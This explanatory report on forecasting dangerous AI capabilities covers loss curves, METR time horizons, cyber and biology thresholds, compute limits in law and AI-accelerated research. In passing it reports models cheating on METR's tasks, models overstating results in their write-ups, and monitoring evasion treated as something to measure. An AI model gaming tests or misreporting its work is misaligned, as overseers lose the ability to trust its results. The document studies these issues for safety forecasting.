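If most of the fall in OpenAI's loss came from a backlog, a forecaster shouldn't extend the slope of 0.156 for several years. The slope of 0.022 is an even worse guide, because it comes from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. If effective compute now grows tenfold a year and the irreducible loss is 0.5, the formula gives about nine months for the loss to fall from 0.76 to 0.69. The average slope since 2022 gives about 15 months. A central estimate for when OpenAI will release a model with a loss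 of 0.69 is therefore late 2027. Spring 2027 is quite possible, since the internal model already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. A release as late as 2030 would probably require another stall.

### Why ability didn't jump with the loss

The ECI shows no jump to match the sevenfold acceleration in loss. On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a note on this discrepancy. They reported that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

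According to Techkoll, their proposed explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Models can write at length on both indices, so the scores reflect this skill as well as the quality of the base model. How much each contributes to the scores of OpenAI's models has changed over time.

These effects could balance. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI's score rises 14 points a year. In 2025, better use of reasoning adds 12 points and lower loss adds 2. In 2026, reasoning adds 4 points and lower loss adds 10. The index would then rise in a straight line even though the loss curve bends sharply.

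OpenAI's scores fit the idea loosely. At the rate implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the 0.141 fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points on Anthropic's version of the index. OpenAI's best released score rose by only about 27, and that includes any further gains from reinforcement learning. Either a given fall in loss has become less valuable, or the loss on OpenAI's code has improved faster than the models' general ability. Better use of output tokens can explain why scores rose while loss was flat, but it doesn't by itself explain why such a large fall in loss added so few points.

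The note proposes a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports. Researchers could test it by scoring the models again with a fixed, short limit on their output. If the explanation is right, most of the gain from 2023 to 2025 should disappear and a break should appear in 2026. It may also be too early to see a change, because the break in the loss came only nine or ten months before the note and few models have appeared since.

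These results partly support the claim that a narrow reading predicts dangerous abilities too late. From 2023 to 2025, a forecaster who tracked OpenAI's loss would have seen almost no progress while its models learned to reason. Ivanov's estimate of gains at fixed loss would help correct that error. In 2026, extending the loss trend would have mispredicted even the loss itself. But a forecaster who noticed the break and assumed that ability would now also rise seven times as fast would have expected dangerous abilities too early. Throughout this period, for abilities that already showed up in test scores, the trend in those scores was a steadier guide than the loss.

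### Limits on development based on loss

Pachocki published the curve partly to support the proposal for common limits, which companies would cross only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes the field will agree to such limits, and connects them with a White House accord in which companies agreed to set standards and best practices. Cotra calls perplexity a natural metric for such limits.

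Loss has advantages for this purpose. Kaplan agrees that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can therefore estimate before a training run whether the model will cross a limit, whereas it can measure a score such as the ECI only once it has a model to test. Lorica notes that loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss doesn't loosen as algorithms improve.

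Kaplan nevertheless argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.88, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports this comparison from Kaplan's reply. The objection is decisive against a limit based on loss alone. It has less force against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements, but that proposal then depends heavily on what those measurements are.

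Developers could also make their loss look worse than it is. Kaplan thinks they could evade the limit with almost no sacrifice, because changes to training could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) makes a related point about the tokeniser. If its tokens covered 10% more text, a loss of 0.761 would rise to about 0.84. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens would prevent this, but it would not stop a developer from leaving certain kinds of text, such as code, out of pretraining and adding them at a later stage.

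Differences in tokenisers and test text also make it hard to apply the same loss limit to two companies. An outside auditor could test every model on a private collection of text, but the mix of code and prose in that collection would favour some models over others. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that comparisons between companies can wait, because the change in loss within one company's family of models matters most at first. A limit could then apply to how far the loss falls from a company's previous model. This would be easier to agree on, but a company that was already ahead would stay ahead.

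Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more dangerous methods. They might train smaller base models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, where mistakes in the training tasks can teach a model to behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where its models practise, and according to 凤凰网 it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. No such limit has yet been in force, so nobody knows how far companies would shift. But the incentive is clear, and the gains since 2024 show that reinforcement learning can make up for much missing progress in loss.

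Companies could also use the time under a limit to find better training methods, which Lorica lists among the problems Anthropic raised. If gw is right about Spud, OpenAI's loss barely changed for two years while its researchers kept working, then fell steeply once the obstacle was gone. A deliberate limit on loss could produce the same pattern, with a jump each time companies agreed to loosen it. To avoid this, an agreement would need to loosen the limit in small steps or restrict research as well as training runs.

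Kaplan would track loss alongside the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. O’Shei also prefers tests of what a model does in an isolated environment, because loss can't show how an agent will behave once it has access to other software. These measures are closer to the danger than loss is, but a developer could lower a capability score by testing a model with poor tools or little time to reason, and no one can test whether a model evades monitoring until it exists.

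Loss is therefore more useful as an early trigger than as the limit itself. If a planned run is likely to reach a loss well below that of a company's previous models, the company could have to complete stricter tests of the finished model before using it. This keeps the main advantage of loss, which is that a company can predict it before training, and the tests would also cover gains from reinforcement learning.

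Limits on the pace of development would also change the forecast, because extrapolating a trend to a date assumes that companies go as fast as they can. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November 2026, out of concern about AI systems improving their successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposes that companies wait a set number of days after training an internal model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. If OpenAI's loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, a six-week pause would lengthen the five months needed to reach a loss of 0.69 by about a quarter, compared with less than 4% at the old slope.

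## Choosing a dangerous capability and dating its arrival

To estimate when a dangerous capability will arrive, a forecaster has to say exactly what the model must be able to do. "Dangerous at cyberattack" is too vague, because two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether models meet that description. A usable definition specifies the harm, a task that stands in for it, the required success rate, the budget and the user. The table gives invented examples.

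| | Cyberattack | Biological weapon | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Criminals shut down a hospital network | A small group releases a known pathogen | AI improves faster than people can check it |
| Task | Take full control of a realistic copy of such a network | Write a laboratory plan that experts judge workable | Finish a project that takes a skilled researcher a month |
| Success rate | 50% | Three times that of people with only a web search | 80% |
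| Budget | $10,000 per attempt | Two weeks with a public model | $50,000 per project |
| User | A gang without expert hackers | People with a biology degree | The developer's own staff |

AI companies set thresholds of their own in safety frameworks, which list the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, has a "High" level for each of these three dangers:

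- In biology, the model gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical threat.
- In cyberattack, it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities.
- In AI research, it is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

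These definitions describe the harm and often the user, but they leave out the success rate and the budget. For example, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Both statements can be true, because the definition of an intern doesn't specify how often it must succeed.

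### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different kinds on one scale, the time they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results:

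$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (T/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $T$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. $H$ is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. A note by METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate:

$$H_p = H\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply that $\beta$ was about 0.8. On the same curve, its horizon would be about nine minutes at 90% success and half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

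A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who kept retrying could therefore hope to complete only about two thirds of such tasks.

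METR published its first results in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months. Progress has since been faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at that rate, which is about the time between the two models.

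### Ability is getting harder to measure

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the second half of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

One reason is a shortage of long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take a person 16 hours or more, and METR called any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Timing people is also expensive. If three experts each attempt a month-long task, METR pays for 500 hours of work to get one data point. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

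The resulting uncertainty is large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the recent rate and almost two years at the long-run rate. METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, stressed how noisy the estimate is.

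Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. When forecasting a dangerous capability, the right way to count such runs depends on the harm. A model that finds a shortcut around a programming exercise hasn't shown that it can do the exercise, but a shortcut that lets an attacker break into a system is still a successful attack.

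The November update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgment tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent rate. The check couldn't rule out that METR gave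 harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a target is

$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

where $d$ is the doubling time, $H_0$ the present horizon and $H^*$ the target. Suppose the target is a task that takes a skilled person a month, or 167 working hours. With a present horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, $t = 3.6 \times \log_2(167/40)$, or about seven months.

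That estimate is for 50% success. Nobody has a firm 80% figure for the newest models, but if their curve has the same slope as GPT-5's, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 7.3 hours. The table's starting date is November 2026. Its last two rows start from rough estimates, explained below, of how OpenAI's agents perform on the company's own research.

| Tasks and success rate | Present horizon | Doublings needed | Date, doubling every 3.6 months | Date, doubling every 6.5 months |
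|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% | 40 hours | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 80% | 7.3 hours | 4.5 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| OpenAI's research, 50% | 2 hours | 6.4 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| OpenAI's research, 80% | 12 minutes | 9.7 | Autumn 2029 | Early 2032 |

Every row has the same target, but the dates span more than four years. On METR's tasks, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds nine months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one. Moving from METR's tasks to OpenAI's research adds even more time.

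The formula treats every doubling of task length as equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that this is wrong for part of the range. It uses 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but elsewhere it rises about in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A doubling time measured while models were improving from 2 to 30 minutes is too short for projecting beyond that range. This can't explain the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, though, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by 2025.

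A larger dispute is about how much the horizons mean for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of agents. Naam estimates that the best horizon at 80% success on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The table's 50% figure for OpenAI comes from Udinmwen's report of 46% success on two-to-four-hour tasks.

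The 133-fold gap is probably too large. Naam got a horizon of 26.7 hours by converting ECI scores, far above the 7.3 hours that GPT-5's curve gives for a newer model. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the gap with OpenAI was 33-fold. Impossible tasks may explain some of the remaining gap. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would make its horizon look more than five times shorter on GPT-5's curve. Correcting for this would still leave a sixfold gap.

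Other evidence suggests the gap is real. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If this slower growth continued, even the latest dates in the table would be too early for research of this kind, but four months is a short period for judging a trend.

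A forecaster should choose the starting horizon based on how closely the dangerous task resembles METR's tasks. Writing a software exploit is a good match because the attacker can check whether it works. Choosing which research direction to pursue is closer to the tasks in the bottom rows. An unadjusted time horizon can easily give dates that are too early, although a narrow reading of scaling laws tends to err in the other direction.

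### Cyberattack, where a trend already exists

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, shows how well a trend can date a specific danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into a cyber-only version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores had risen linearly since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

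A forecaster who extended the line in early April would therefore have expected a model this strong in about November. A seven-month error is modest for a forecast made years ahead, but it would have been serious for a software company that had planned to finish its repairs by October.

The lead applies to exploit development, which means turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in finding vulnerabilities. After Mythos Preview came out, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised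 four false alarms. Forecasters therefore have to hold the budget fixed when predicting how well models will find vulnerabilities, or they will mistake higher spending for higher ability.

Scale may explain much of Mythos's jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos was on trend, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to train larger models. If so, a forecaster who had dismissed larger training runs would have been more surprised than one who still tracked them.

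The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, a seven-month lead is a little less than one doubling.

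AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In the Cooling Tower simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The simulations also lacked the defences of a well-run network, and Quinn reports that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. By the definition in the first table, Mythos Preview was near the cyberattack threshold for poorly defended targets, but it was unknown how close it was for better-defended ones.

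### Biology, where no clock exists

Time horizons are a poor measure of biological weapons risk, because the worry is mostly about what a model adds to a person's abilities. Researchers measure this with uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. If 10% of the unaided group and 30% of the aided group succeed, the uplift is threefold.

AISI's trends report found that models already answered questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments better than people with doctorates in the field. It also found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as people who had only the internet. Laboratory tests confirmed that the plans were feasible.

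By the first table's definition, models have already passed the threshold of threefold uplift in planning. Producing a pathogen from a plan also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and it is uncertain how much a model can help with these. The few uplift studies used different tasks and participants, so they don't establish a trend. A forecaster can reasonably give a date for workable written plans, but can defend only a wide range of dates for a finished weapon, and that range should include the present.

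### What a developer leaves out

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in how dangerous they are, because developers choose the training data. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

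The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%. Much of the rest probably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product. A user could also make up for part of the loss by trying again. If attempts were independent, two tries at an 81% success rate would succeed at least once 96% of the time.

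Scaling laws don't describe any of this, so a forecaster who estimates hacking ability from compute or average loss would give both versions nearly the same date. Filtering might delay some dangers for longer, particularly those that depend more on specialised facts than on general skill. Biology is the obvious candidate, though we can't tell from the Kimi result whether filtering works better there.

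### Three dates for one ability

A dangerous capability appears first in a model inside an AI lab, then in a publicly released model, and finally in a model whose weights anyone can download. Each date matters for different dangers, so forecasters should state which one they are estimating.

A dangerous capability first exists inside a laboratory, where staff can use it before the public knows about it and spies can try to steal it. For automated AI research, this is the date that matters, because developers can put the model to work without selling it. It's also the hardest date to observe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can therefore often estimate this date only by working backwards from later releases.

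After general release, many more people can try to misuse the model, but the company can still refuse requests, watch for attacks and close accounts. Developers can also release in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that an early internal version of that model had been very close in cyber ability to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released without any such restriction. Anthropic's restriction could therefore limit access only to the cyber ability its model had beyond what OpenAI was already selling.

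Once a model's **weights can be downloaded**, users can remove its refusals, run it where nobody is watching and train missing material back in, and the developer can't recall it. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones on the ECI, while AISI's trends report cited a lag of four to eight months. The gap between a model's release and the release of its weights can be much shorter, because some developers publish the weights of their best models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after the model itself.

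In the first row of the date table, for example, mid-2027 is a date for general release, because METR mostly measures public models. If the best internal model is six months ahead, as Anthropic's recently was on its own index, a laboratory would have the ability around January 2027. An open-weight lag of three to eight months puts the downloadable version between October 2027 and March 2028. For a biological threat that a company's safeguards would otherwise block, the open-weight date may be the most important.

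### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need attention, because developers can calculate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

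President Biden's executive order of 2023 also used a threshold of $10^{26}$, but required reports at $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialised model could be more dangerous than a large general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these numbers marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Grok 4 used 50 times the EU's threshold and five times California's. A threshold can still give useful warning if lawmakers set it below the level they fear. Suppose they expect danger at $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations and require tests at $10^{27}$. With the largest runs growing fivefold a year, they would have a year's warning. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year, and the warning would shrink to about seven months.

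Models below a fixed compute threshold also become more capable over time. With the same threefold yearly saving in compute, a model trained on $10^{26}$ operations three years after SB 53 would perform like one trained on $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ with 2025 methods. This is already a practical problem, since Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations. If Anthropic's figure includes all the training that California counts, the state's definition leaves out some of the most capable models in the world.

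Lowering the threshold would cover those models, along with many harmless ones. Limits based on loss avoid this drift but, like compute thresholds, can miss gains from post-training. It makes more sense to use compute to choose which models to test, and then use the test results to determine which need stricter safeguards. The EU's law allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users.

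## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

AI models now help researchers find better training methods, which produce more capable models that can help more with the next round. In one case described by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after a fairly vague prompt. Extrapolating from scaling laws fitted to past data leaves out any increase in this help. Ho and colleagues, for example, estimated the threefold yearly saving in compute from models released up to 2023, when people did almost all the research.

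If AI doubled the pace at which researchers find savings, they would find two years' worth every year, and the yearly saving would be ninefold instead of threefold. With physical compute growing threefold a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would then take 2.1 years instead of 3.1. This assumes that the pace doubles once and stays there, but it could keep rising, because each generation of models would speed up work on the next.

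### A simple model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the feedback with a single number, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a developer gets from a fixed set of chips. If $S$ is software efficiency and $R$ is cumulative research effort, then $S \propto R^{\,r}$.

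Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research each month. However, the next doubling also takes more research than the last, by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table works through one case of each, with a first doubling that takes four months.

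| Doubling of software efficiency | Months, if $r = 1.5$ | Months, if $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Third | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| Fifth | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 13 | 40 |

With $r = 1.5$, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 19 months. That can't happen, so $r$ must fall at some point as good ideas run out. Eth and Davidson also consider training time. The sixth doubling in this example would take about five weeks, much less than the three or four months of a large training run. A developer could use some of the new efficiency to shorten its runs, but would then have less left for making models more capable.

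### Estimates of r

A common way to estimate $r$, given by Davidson, is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. Neither rate is well known. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5-fold to twofold a year. Compute for experiments, which researchers also need, has been growing faster. If researchers and compute matter equally and grow twofold and fivefold a year, respectively, total inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year ($\sqrt{2 \times 5}$).

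| Yearly saving from better methods | $r$, counting researchers only | $r$, counting researchers and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 2.1× | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 3× | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| 10× | 3.32 | 2.00 |

These values fall on both sides of 1, and the published savings differ enough that the choice between them decides the result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. It separates capability, which lets AI take over a larger share of research tasks, from efficiency, which lets AI do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already handles. Acceleration can sustain itself without extra chips or people only if both improve fast enough. Capability probably does, but efficiency is "on the knife-edge", and the acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress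 accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that outcome.

All these estimates come from a period when people did the research and compute grew quickly. The value of $r$ could be different if AI does the research on a fixed set of chips.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence that the feedback has begun is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR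 took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In their main analysis, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got a factor of 1.4.

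METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's guess that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and they shortened their forecasts as a result. Raising 2 to the power 0.8 gives the same figure. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, gives 1.2 and 2.4.

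Outsiders can check very little of this. METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The benchmark analysis is public, but it can't by itself distinguish a small acceleration from a threefold one.

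The redactions also affect how early the public learns of a change. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup of its research below a factor of two, but the private version said it was plausible that the overall figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

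### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the productivity of researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast.
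2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping it going for months takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

The second step depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour counted for two thirds of research instead of half, about three to five times as much labour would be enough. If it counted for one third, it would take 8 to 27 times as much.

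Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of about twelvefold in informal Slack polls, which Cotra notes is close to the tenfold estimate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speedup.

A third estimate is based on code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that under standard economic assumptions the extra code still implies researchers are more than twice as productive, provided its quality has not dropped, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Together, the three estimates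 make a large gain in labour plausible, but they can't confirm that Anthropic's progress has doubled.

### A reasoning gain that came late

nostalgebraist's rival explanation is that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had already had in 2024. nostalgebraist points out that the industry's frontier has not sped up twice, which would have made it four times as fast as the original trend.

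Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with the same pace before and after. The scores of unreleased internal models don't fit a single jump, because they kept climbing quickly. But nostalgebraist proposes a lasting change of slope, so these scores support either explanation in this dispute equally well.

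A comparison with OpenAI fits nostalgebraist's account less well. dprkay reads the new trend in METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the break. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's best released models gained about 17 points a year after o3, so Anthropic was already improving at close to OpenAI's reasoning-era pace before it sped up. Claude Sonnet had also gained 10.5 points at constant loss by early 2025, which looks like an earlier reasoning gain. This evidence is limited because it comes from few models and Anthropic tested OpenAI's models only in their public settings.

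dprkay fits the same data with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one, and suspects that the pace has only recently reached twofold. Hiring may have contributed too. Two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, one of them as the biggest factor, while another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted and METR labelled as unrelated to AI.

METR's view that AI now causes most of the acceleration is more likely right than not, because its staff saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not. The next year should help settle this. Anthropic's progress would stay on its new straight line if the acceleration came from a late gain in reasoning, but would bend upwards again if AI were speeding up AI research more and more.

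### Testing whether models can invent a method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do a harder part of research, discovering a new technique. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models a problem that people had recently made progress on and asked them to find their own improvement. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper on this method, and they could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

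GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence about the ability to invent one. This problem will recur, because a test based on a published discovery stops being useful once models train on it.

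One task isn't enough to estimate a general success rate, but other evidence suggests the same thing. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, let newer models run their own research without internet access, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled ones in the literature.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more experiments. Models can speed up research considerably while people still supply the ideas. A forecaster should not treat that speedup as evidence that AI can already run the whole research process, and should discount agents' own accounts of what they have discovered.

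### Experiments, judgment and scale

The simple model leaves out experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute is fixed, doubling AI labour increases research by only 41%. Progress then accelerates only if $r$ is above 2. In the table of estimates that count compute, even a tenfold yearly saving gives an $r$ that barely reaches 2.

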